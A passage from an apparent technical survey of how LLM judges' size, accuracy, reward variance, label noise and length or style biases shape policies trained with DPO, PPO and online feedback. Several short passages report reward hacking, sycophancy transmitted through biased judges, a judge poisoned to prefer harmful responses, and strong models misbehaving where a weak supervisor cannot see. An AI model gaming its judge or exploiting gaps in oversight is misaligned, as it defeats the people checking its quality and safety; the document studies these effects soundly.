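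The same experiment shows that a judge's agreement with people can be a poor guide to how useful its labels are. At 60.6% agreement, the judge's labels produced a policy almost a full point better than the randomly corrupted labels did. The judge errs mostly on close pairs, so with its labels the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses was 1.2, down from 1.5. Random reversals affect obvious pairs as often as close ones and would shrink the gap to about 0.3.

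The gap between the two rows with 0% agreement, 4.01 and 1.53, remains to be explained. Part of it comes from the responses the policies imitated. Those the judge chose when it disagreed with crowdworkers score 5.17 on average, while those crowdworkers rejected score 4.23 overall. The judge's choices also follow a consistent rule, learned from many thousands of human comparisons. The rule might, for example, favour specific answers over vague ones. The disputed pairs are, by selection, those where the rule and the crowdworkers favour different responses. But a policy that learns the rule from those pairs will apply it to all of its own responses, where the rule usually favours the better one. Nobody has tested this account directly, though it fits the numbers better than imitation alone does.

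Tao and Li also tested whether the policy was copying its judge. For each test prompt, they measured how similar each model's response was to the one crowdworkers had preferred, then checked how well these similarity scores correlated between models. The scores of the policy trained on the judge's labels correlated more closely with those of the policy trained on human labels ($R^2 = 0.58$) than with the judge's ($R^2 = 0.49$). This is at best weak evidence against copying, because the two policies start from the same pretrained model and the judge is a tenth of their size, so one would expect the policies to write more like each other whatever the labels were.

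### A rerun in 2026

Afzali and colleagues reran the method as a baseline for their own, which weights labels by the judge's confidence. They gave the judge 30% of the human labels and trained policies on the other 70% of the pairs for five epochs, whereas Tao and Li had used one. OPT-125M labelled pairs for the OPT policies, and Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled them for Qwen 2.5 policies with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

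They measured how often a reward model scored the finished policy's response above the SFT model's, rather than averaging gold rewards. This helps with the question about SFT, because a policy at 50% has gained nothing from DPO, however much it gained from SFT. The table averages four policy sizes in each family.

| Policies | Dataset | Human labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | HH-RLHF | 59.9% | 61.2% |
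| OPT | TL;DR | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | HH-RLHF | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | TL;DR | 58.1% | 58.7% |

On HH-RLHF, the rerun supports the original finding, and the judge's labels improved policies beyond SFT alone. The judge's labels also did about as well as human labels when the judge and policy came from different families, averaging 66.0% versus 65.0% across nine such comparisons.

On TL;DR, by contrast, DPO on OPT-125M's labels left the OPT policies no better than the SFT model on average, and the 1.3B policy did worse, at 44.7%. One bad run can't explain the shortfall against human labels, because it appeared at all four policy sizes and, for the 13B policy, with two alternatives to the DPO loss. The 13B policy scored 49.7% with OPT-125M's labels and 53.3% with human labels under one alternative, and 47.7% and 54.2% under the other.

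Tao and Li had found that the judge's labels gave better results at every size on this dataset, apparently with the same reward model scoring the outputs. The papers differ in the length of training and the share of human labels the judge received, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Both results could also be right. Tao and Li's scores include the benefit of SFT, so OPT-125M may have picked summaries that were good to imitate, while DPO on its labels may have added nothing further.

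### The moving baseline

The comparison with the SFT model also has a weakness. Afzali and colleagues ran SFT on the preferred responses in each set of labels, so the policies trained on human labels and on the judge's labels started from different SFT models. They don't say whether they compared every policy with one shared SFT model or each policy with its own.

If each policy was compared with its own SFT model, a policy could score higher just because its SFT model was weaker. Suppose a policy trained on human labels beats its SFT model 60% of the time, and a policy trained on the judge's labels beats its own 61% of the time. Suppose also that the SFT model trained on the responses humans chose beats the one trained on the responses the judge chose 55% of the time. If win rates follow Bradley–Terry, the policy trained on human labels would beat the other in about 54% of direct comparisons,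 despite its lower score in the table. Differences of about a point on HH-RLHF therefore can't establish which labels are better.

Chance is a problem here too, because Afzali and colleagues ran each setting only once. They report quite different scores for what should be the same policies. With human labels on HH-RLHF, OPT-1.3B scores 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another, and Qwen2.5-7B scores 71.1% and 61.8%. When scores vary this much, only patterns that recur across several policies are good evidence.

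GPT-4's evaluations also cast doubt on the OPT results. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 gave the 13B policy a win rate of 44.6% when it was trained on the judge's labels and 43.9% when it was trained on human labels, whereas the reward model had given both about 57%. Afzali and colleagues describe these as win rates against the SFT model, but the prompt they print has GPT-4 compare the policy's response with the dataset's chosen one. The two evaluators were closer on Qwen2.5-14B, for which GPT-4 gave win rates of 80.7% with the judge's labels and 75.9% with human labels.

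### A judge that knows one dataset

In the HH-RLHF experiments above, the small judge learned from the same dataset it later labeled pairs from. Afzali and colleagues tried several ways of making the judge's task harder.

They first changed the mix of human labels used to train a Qwen2.5-0.5B judge, but kept the pairs it labelled for a 7B policy evenly split between harmlessness and helpfulness.

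| Judge's training labels | Policy's score on harmlessness | Policy's score on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 80% harmlessness, 20% helpfulness | 59.3% | 54.8% |
| Half and half | 57.1% | 58.9% |
| 20% harmlessness, 80% helpfulness | 52.2% | 62.4% |

The policy took on whatever emphasis the judge had learned, and deliberate tampering with the judge also affected the policy. Afzali and colleagues trained a judge for helpfulness and added examples that labeled a harmful response as the better one. As the share of these examples in the judge's training data rose from 5% to 20%, the policy's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 70.1% to 62.2%.

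The largest drop came when Afzali and colleagues had the policy, Qwen2.5-3B, generate new response pairs throughout training and used the small judge to label them. The policy scored 56.3% on HH-RLHF and 44.1% on TL;DR, compared with 63.3% and 56.1% when the same kind of judge labelled the fixed pairs. The judge had been trained only on responses from older models, and the policy's responses were quite different. In a plot of numerical summaries of the texts, they fell in a separate region from both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset.

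The judge's size doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The same procedure reached 85.3% and 66.9% with a ready-made reward model of about the same size (half a billion parameters). Some of that lead could come from preferences this reward model shares with the one used for evaluation. Afzali and colleagues attribute their judge's failure to its training data and suggest updating the judge continuously as the policy changes, which would require a steady supply of new human labels.

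## When a larger judge gives a better policy

A fair test of judge size changes the judge while keeping the policy, prompts and training method the same. The few experiments that come close to this have produced conflicting results. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, found that a larger judge made the policy far better, while other tests found almost no difference. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how each experiment used the judge's verdicts to train the policy.

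### Judging responses as the policy writes them

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small to summarise Reddit posts with online DPO. At each step, a prompted judge rather than a reward model compared two new summaries. They repeated the training with three sizes of PaLM 2 as the judge. The table shows how often each resulting policy beat four others, according to Gemini Pro, another Google model.

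| Judge | vs SFT model | vs offline DPO | vs RLAIF | vs RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-Small | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Small | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| Large | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

The offline DPO and RLHF policies learned from human labels on fixed pairs, while the RLAIF policy learned from PaLM 2 Large's labels through a reward model.

Even the smallest judge improved the policy a lot, enough to match RLHF, but the Large judge improved it much more. If win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model, the policy trained with Large would beat the one trained with Small in 75–84% of direct comparisons, depending on the column used, while the policy trained with Small would beat the one trained with Extra-Small in only 59–63%.

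That is odd, because label agreement shows the opposite pattern. When Lee and colleagues tested judges on summaries, going from Extra-Small to Small added 11 points of agreement with people, and going from Small to Large added only 4. One possible reason is that they measured agreement on fixed pairs where the annotator felt confident. In online DPO, both summaries come from the same policy, so the judge probably sees many more close pairs.

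Gemini Pro may also share some of Large's preferences, and online DPO with Large tended to produce longer responses, which may have helped it. But human raters also scored the policy trained with Large clearly higher, at 3.95 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.41 for the one trained with Extra-Small. At equal length, they preferred the Large-trained policy's summaries to those of the offline DPO, RLAIF and RLHF policies.

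Guo and colleagues then trained PaLM 2 Small to give helpful answers, with either the smaller Extra-Small or the larger Large as the judge. With Extra-Small, the policy beat the SFT model 77.4% of the time and offline DPO 59.4% of the time. With Large, the figures were 92.2% and 89.3%. So the smaller judge worked better than fixed human labels here, and the larger judge worked better still. Extra-Small also handled new responses from the policy, unlike the half-billion-parameter judge that Afzali and colleagues had trained on older models' responses.

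A large judge also costs the most in online training. The policy trained with Large overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or 512,000 verdicts. Lambert puts the price of a frontier model's label at just under a cent, so these verdicts would cost about \$5,000. A developer with access to a much stronger model should also consider having it write responses for SFT, which Sharma and colleagues found could work better than using it as a judge.

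### The same judges behind a reward model

Lee and colleagues used the same family of judges on the same kind of summaries, but they trained a reward model on the judge's labels and then used it to train the policy. The policy trained with Extra-Small's labels beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with Large's. After a correction for summary length, both win rates were 59%.

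Training a reward model seems to remove much of the difference between judges. Large's and Extra-Small's labels differed by about 15 points in their agreement with human preferences, but the reward models trained on them differed by only about 8. The one trained on Large's labels picked the human-preferred summary in 74.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 66.4% for the one trained on Extra-Small's. Random labeling errors partly cancel in training. The reward model was also always the size of Extra-Small, so it may have been unable to learn everything in Large's labels.

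Guo and colleagues tested more directly how much is lost by using a reward model. They ran online DPO with the RLAIF reward model as the judge instead of PaLM 2 Large. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained using PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Part of this gap may come from the reward model becoming outdated as the policy changed.

So a developer who plans to train a small reward model on the labels may gain little from a larger judge. The saving from a small judge is also modest in that case, because the judge labels each pair only once, before reinforcement learning starts.

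### Two points of label agreement

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate judge of the same size trains a better policy. They trained one policy on PaLM 2 Large's labels from a one-line prompt (76.1% agreement) and another on its labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning (78.0%). Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

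That looks like a large gain from two points of agreement, and Lee and colleagues suggest that small gains in agreement may matter. Their other results make this hard to accept as a general rule. The two policies won 63% and 67% of comparisons against the SFT model, a difference of 4 points. Replacing the Extra-Small judge with the Large one raised agreement by 15 points but the win rate by only 3.

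The better policy also came from the less accurate reward model. That model, trained on the detailed prompt's labels, was right on 74.2% of held-out pairs, while the one trained on the one-line prompt's labels was right on 77.9%.

Chance could explain some of this, since what seems to be the same detailed-prompt recipe beat the SFT model 67% of the time in this test and 71% in the main results. The detailed prompt may also have changed what the judge rewarded in ways that agreement doesn't capture. It defines coherence, accuracy and coverage at some length, while the one-line prompt is only a question about which summary is better.

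### Large judges that are nearly interchangeable

*Tulu 3* (2024) tried five judges before choosing one for its pipeline. It had each judge rate the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a policy with DPO on each set of ratings.

*The Fellowship of the LLMs* (2024) used Cohen's kappa to measure how well some of the same models agree with people. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows both sets of results.

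| Judge | Trained policy's average on 12 benchmark scores | Kappa on PandaLM | Kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 0.613 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 0.597 | 0.387 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.523 | 0.339 |

The policies rank in the same order as their judges, but the best and worst differ by only 0.7 points, which could be noise. The policies trained with the two Llama judges differed most on AlpacaEval, which is scored by a model (21.5 with the 405B judge and 18.6 with the 70B judge). Their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were the same.

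The developers chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, price and speed. Given these results, that was sensible.

The pairs were probably easy to label. UltraFeedback's responses come from a range of models, and the Tülu 3 recipe pairs the highest-rated of four responses with a random lower-rated one, so many pairs will have a clear winner.

However, none of these judges is small. The developers ran most of their data tests on an 8B policy, so the 70B judge was probably much larger than the model trained on its labels. The results show that using the very largest judge gained little, but not how an 8B or 1B judge would have done.

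### A reward model five times as large

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied the size of the reward model used to train a policy, Tülu 2 13B, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward models had 13 or 70 billion parameters. At each size, one learned from UltraFeedback alone and one from a larger mix of datasets.

RewardBench and best-of-16 test the reward models directly. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the right response from a pair. In best-of-16, the SFT model writes sixteen responses and the reward model picks one. The table shows the results of both tests, followed by the results of PPO.

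| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Grade-school maths after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 46.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Trained on UltraFeedback, the 70B model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 but improved the PPO policy's average by only 0.6 points. The best-of-16 figures cover only the tests with long answers, so the two gains aren't on quite the same scale. The 13B model trained on the mix had the best RewardBench score but produced the worst policy of the four.

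Most of the 0.6 points came from maths. Results were similar for a policy based on Llama 3 8B, which averaged 65.8 with a 70B reward model and 64.9 with an 8B one. The larger reward model also raised the reasoning score from 57.0 to 60.8. The researchers recommend a large reward model but add that the 13B one does almost as well when compute is limited.

### How an accurate judge can teach slowly

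A judge's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this can matter more. Their key quantity is the *reward variance*, which is how spread out a judge's scores are over the responses that the policy actually writes:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

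Suppose a policy gives one of four responses to a prompt, each with probability 25%, and two judges score them.

| Response | True quality | Flat judge | Wide judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.2 |

The flat judge orders all six pairs correctly. The wide judge reverses B and C, so it orders five of the six correctly. But the wide judge's reward variance is 0.075, which is 150 times the flat judge's 0.0005.

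A policy gradient step changes each response's logit (the number that sets its probability) by an amount proportional to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 under the flat judge and by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 under the wide one. After one step, the policy's average true quality has gone from 0.500 to 0.501 with the flat judge and to 0.511 with the wide judge. The less accurate judge improves the policy about nine times as fast.

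Longer training would improve the policy trained with the flat judge, but a KL penalty would limit the improvement. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the optimal policy gives a final average quality of 0.55 under the flat judge and 0.78 under the wide one. The flat judge's scores are too close together to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Developers do normalise judges' scores, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments, but scores multiplied by a constant can still be too flat for a particular policy. The judge may give most of its range of scores to responses that the policy never writes. If it scores fluent text near 0.5 and gibberish near −1, its scores are well spread on a varied test set but flat for a fluent policy. The same judge could be a good teacher for a policy that often produces gibberish, so a judge's usefulness depends on the policy.

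Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{0}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the judge's own score, and accuracy doesn't appear in it. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so they also tested the idea on real models.

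### Six reward models and one policy

In their main test, they used Pythia-2.8B as the policy and ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels. The share of training pairs that came from the policy itself ranged from none to all, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with ArmoRM for comparison.

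| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model never orders a pair wrongly, but it raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models even raised the gold reward more than ArmoRM did, although the gold reward is ArmoRM's own score.

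After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. We shouldn't conclude much from the negative correlation, because it comes from six reward models, and the researchers designed one of them to have high accuracy but low reward variance. They say the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models.

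The accuracy columns may matter more for anyone choosing a small judge. Of the five trained reward models, the one trained without any of the policy's responses was the most accurate on UltraFeedback pairs, so a developer who compared judges on a standard test set would have picked it. But it was the least accurate on the policy's own responses, and Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking.

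In another experiment, which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy being trained. Size didn't reliably predict even accuracy, since a 3B reward model scored 90.9 on RewardBench and an 8B one scored 74.5. High reward variance wasn't enough to make a reward model work well. One 2B model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise with it.

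### Why DPO is different

None of this carries over directly to DPO with hard labels, because it discards the scores. In the example with four responses, the flat judge would label all six pairs correctly and the wide judge only five, so the flat judge would be the better choice. It would also be the better choice for best-of-n selection, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

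Reward variance can't explain why the Tülu 3 judges performed so similarly, because that test used DPO. It might help explain why the 70B reward model in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* helped so much with best-of-16 but so little with PPO. That explanation is a guess, and it would require the 70B model's scores to be less spread out than the 13B model's.

### Where size should help

The strongest argument for a large judge is that a judge can't reward a correct answer if it can't tell that the answer is correct. Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, for instance, did little better than guessing on JudgeBench's difficult questions.

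*Unpacking DPO and PPO* provides some direct evidence for maths. With training prompts from a set of grade-school maths problems, the 70B reward models produced large gains on that test, and the best policy rose from 46% to 62%. The 13B model trained on UltraFeedback did worse on maths prompts than on the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on.

But if the correct answers are known, a developer can check the model's answers against them without a judge. *Tulu 3* did this for grade-school maths, and rewarding only correct final answers worked better than adding a reward model's score to that reward. A large judge is more likely to be worth its price for proofs and other work that has no short answer to check.

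The measurements don't support the argument for code and factual claims, though it is just as plausible there. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, moving from the smaller to the 70B reward model lowered the coding score from 47.7 to 47.3 for the 13B policy and from 55.9 to 55.0 for the Llama 3 policy. Factuality scores also fell slightly for both. The factuality tests mostly measure what the policy already knows, and preference training barely changed the scores with any reward model, so these tests may be weak evidence about whether a larger judge would catch more false claims in long answers.

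Whether a larger judge helps also depends on how close the compared responses are in quality. Suppose a small judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and a larger judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| True gap in quality | Small judge is right | Larger judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 56% |

A larger judge helps most when the gap in quality between two responses is moderate. It adds little when the gap is wide or when the responses are almost equal, and mistakes on almost equal pairs do little harm anyway. This would fit the difference between Tülu 3's varied pairs and Guo and colleagues' pairs from a single policy, though neither paper measured the gaps.

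Long training against one judge is another reason to choose a more accurate one. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate reward models could give a faster start, but the gold reward then levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate ones usually reached a given gold reward while moving less far from the starting policy. The 70B reward model in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also worked well with a weaker KL penalty than the 13B one.

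A developer can also collect only a few verdicts from the large judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, with a second copy of Haiku as the everyday judge. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, supplies written feedback that the Haiku judge can use. The paper treats training directly on Opus's scores as the best achievable result but too expensive in practice, and examines how much of that result can be achieved with a limited number of Opus reviews.

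### Which judge to pay for

| Situation | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The judge labels the policy's new responses throughout training | Larger | Measured for summaries and helpfulness by Guo and colleagues |
| The labels train a small reward model first | Small may do | Measured for summaries by Lee and colleagues, with one policy per judge |
| Fixed pairs from many models | A mid-priced large judge | Measured down to 70B in *Tulu 3*; inferred for anything smaller |
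| One narrow task with thousands of human labels | A small judge trained on them | Measured by Tao and Li, for a 1.3B policy |
| Maths without checkable answers | Larger | Inferred from gains on grade-school problems |
| Code and factual claims | Larger | Inferred; the available scores show no gain |
| Long reinforcement learning against one judge | The most accurate on the policy's own responses, if its scores are well spread | Measured by Razin and colleagues on small policies; inferred for large ones |

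## How a judge's errors reach the trained policy

Two judges can be equally accurate and train very different policies. Suppose the longer response is better in half of a dataset's pairs. A careless judge gets 20% of its labels wrong at random. A length-biased judge is always right when the longer response is better, but wrong in 40% of the pairs where the shorter one is. Both are right 80% of the time, so measuring label agreement can't distinguish them. But the careless judge prefers the longer response in 50% of all pairs and the length-biased judge does in 70%, so only the length-biased judge trains the policy to write longer responses.

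Small judges make both kinds of error. Even position bias becomes a random error if the responses appear in random order, because it then doesn't favour any particular kind of response.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $p$ be the probability that an accurate judge prefers a given response, and suppose that chance then reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The response now wins with probability

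$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

If one response is preferred with probability $p = 0.9$ and the judge flips each label with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that response is labeled the winner with probability 0.74. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two rewards is the log-odds of winning, so the gap a model learns from many such labels falls from log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The gap is about half as large, but it keeps the right sign at any flip rate below one half.

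At the DPO optimum, a reward gap of $g$ multiplies the odds between two responses by $\exp(g/\beta)$, relative to the reference model. Random label flips shrink the learned gaps, so when the gaps are small, the flips act much like a stronger KL penalty. A policy trained with 20% of its labels flipped ends up about the same as one trained on clean labels with $\beta/0.6$ in place of $\beta$.

### A consistent bonus changes the answer

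Suppose the judge adds 1.5 to the score of the longer response. If that response is actually worse by 1, the judge scores it 0.5 higher than the shorter one (−1 + 1.5 = +0.5). The judge then prefers the worse response 62% of the time, compared with 27% for an accurate judge. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the worse response by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. Accurate labels would have divided those odds by about 22,000. A larger $\beta$ reduces this error (the factor is only 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$), but it also limits how much the policy learns from correct labels.

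Mixing in unbiased labels doesn't remove the problem. If only 30% of the labels carry the bonus, the longer of two equally good responses wins 59.5% of the time, so the learned gap is 0.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap still makes the longer response about 47 times as likely, relative to the reference model.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about human raters whose judgment is skewed by distress. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira and colleagues had applied to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse the user's stated beliefs. A judge that gives a small bonus for agreeing with the user would pass on sycophancy in the same way. The argument relies on a mathematical model, though, and the paper's parameter values are illustrative rather than measured.

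### What limited training changes

In practice, training stops long before the optimum. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same gradient weight, so reversing a label exactly reverses that pair's update. If the judge reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, the update averaged over many pairs has the same direction as with clean labels but only $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the length.

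The errors also add random variation around that average, which takes more pairs to cancel out. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) estimate that a noise-corrected version of DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as plain DPO with clean labels.

| Share of labels reversed | Pairs needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
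| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The same factor appears in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025), which analyzes policies after a limited number of training steps. Im and Li also find that the harm depends on how well the policy's internal representations separate examples that call for different answers. If the separation is good, the policy keeps ranking new pairs correctly until the flip rate gets close to one half, but if it is poor, accuracy declines roughly in line with the noise.

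One experiment tested noise tolerance on statements that either do or don't express some attitude, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated the statements best and tolerated the most noise, followed by its base version and then Llama-3.2-3B. This is mildly encouraging for the use of small judges, since a larger policy may cope better with their random errors. But the comparison involves only three models, and choosing between two fixed answers is much simpler than writing a response.

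Longer training can undo some of this tolerance. As the policy learns, DPO's gradient weights shift toward the mislabelled pairs. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B for three epochs and tracked the share of each batch's gradient that came from the 30% of pairs with the strongest gradients. That share rose during training, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. This could be one reason OPT-125M's labels did badly on TL;DR in Afzali and colleagues' longer training runs.

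Systematic errors add up instead of canceling out. Each time a length-biased judge wrongly prefers the longer response, the update pushes the policy toward longer responses. Length is also much easier to learn than quality. A policy tends to copy mistakes that follow a simple rule, but it can avoid a judge's scattered mistakes because no simple rule would reproduce them.

### How much noise costs

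Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of random errors by adding them on purpose. Their policy was T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the correct labels. The SFT model wrote eight responses to each prompt from TL;DR and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and the researchers grouped these into four random pairs. They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, in one of three ways:

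- reversing labels at random
- picking each winner with a probability that depends on the gap in gold reward, so that most errors fall on close pairs
- adding random noise to each response's gold reward before comparing the two

The win rate after DPO is how often the gold model scored the policy's response above the SFT model's. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, ten more points of noise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the SFT model more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but not with 50%. This steepening fits the table above, where the number of pairs needed grows slowly at first and then very quickly.

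The estimated noise rate in commonly used preference data is 20–40%, which is close to where the damage accelerates. When prompted to judge pairs of summaries, PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on 62.7% of them, so its noise rate would be about 37% if the human labels were all correct.

At a given noise rate, the three kinds of error did similar harm. This seems to contradict Tao and Li's result that a judge's labels worked much better than randomly corrupted human labels with the same agreement. The likely explanation is that the corrupted labels were noisier. The judge's noise rate was about 29% by the earlier rough calculation, while reversing 39.4% of the crowdworkers' labels, some of which were already wrong, gives about 45%. A difference that large would matter a great deal on Gao and colleagues' curve.

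None of the paper's three methods produces systematic errors, because in each the better response is still more likely to win as long as the noise rate is below 50%. The finding that the type of noise hardly matters therefore doesn't extend to a length-biased judge.

They also tried to reduce the harm with a stronger KL penalty and with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The stronger penalty didn't help in general, which makes sense if random label flips already hold the policy too close to the reference model. More dropout made the policy significantly worse.

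Label noise can also build up over repeated rounds of training. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a Llama 3.2 3B policy trained on clean labels improved its score from 58.2 after the first round to 63.9 after the third. With a noise ratio of 0.7, its score fell from 49.2 to 42.8. If that ratio is the share of reversed labels, most labels were wrong, so the decline is expected.

### Length and formatting

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) shows that even large judges can have a strong systematic preference. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each response an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models under test, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

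They then altered the responses of one 8B model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every response | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Blander wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A policy trained on verdicts like these would gain much more by writing at length than by getting its facts right. That may already have happened, because the benchmark ranked an 8B model above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute the ranking to the model's verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers, and call this "stylistic reward hacking". But they studied judges that score benchmarks, and didn't train a policy on the verdicts.

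Geng and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training policies on the same response pairs with two sets of labels. One set came from GPT-4o, and the other always preferred the larger model's response. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 more characters per response than the other policy. They suspect this was due to GPT-4o's preference for long responses.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also varies the labels, by correcting the judge. The researchers ran DPO on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with labels from an ordinary reward model, then with labels from the same model after adjusting neurons linked to particular biases. The policies used more words, more bold text and more paragraphs after training on the ordinary labels, but these features hardly changed with the corrected labels. In the sample responses, for example, Gemma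 2 went from five paragraphs to six with the corrected labels, and Llama 3 stayed the same. A few sample responses are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Geng and colleagues' result.

*BA-DPO* (2026) checks both whether a policy writes longer answers and whether it has learned the annotators' preference for length. After DPO on MultiPref, a 0.5B policy wrote answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's, and an 8B policy wrote answers 68 tokens longer. The paper also tests how well each policy's implicit reward predicts the annotators' choices on new pairs. The predictions were better on pairs that differed in length than on pairs that didn't, by 0.13 for the smaller policy and 0.09 for the larger. So both policies had learned to use length as a clue, the larger one somewhat less.

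Length bias can be hard to spot on the training pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites measurements by Park and colleagues in which a DPO policy's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on pairs like those in its training data, but substantially on responses the policy wrote itself. A developer checking whether length bias has reached the policy should therefore look at the policy's own responses.

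### Harm that the judge can't see

A judge can also fail by missing something, which matters most when the policy's training goals conflict. Suppose a harmful response scores 0.5 higher than a safe one on helpfulness, and a judge that recognises the harm subtracts 2 from the harmful response's score. The gap becomes −1.5, and the policy learns to avoid the harmful response. If the judge doesn't recognise the harm, the gap stays at +0.5, and at $\beta = 0.1$ training multiplies the odds of the harmful response over the safe one by 148.

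*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) tests for this pattern with weak models supervising stronger ones under conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The strong models behaved well in areas the weak supervisor knew about but misbehaved in areas it didn't. The problem got worse as the capability gap widened, which counts against using a very small judge for safety training.

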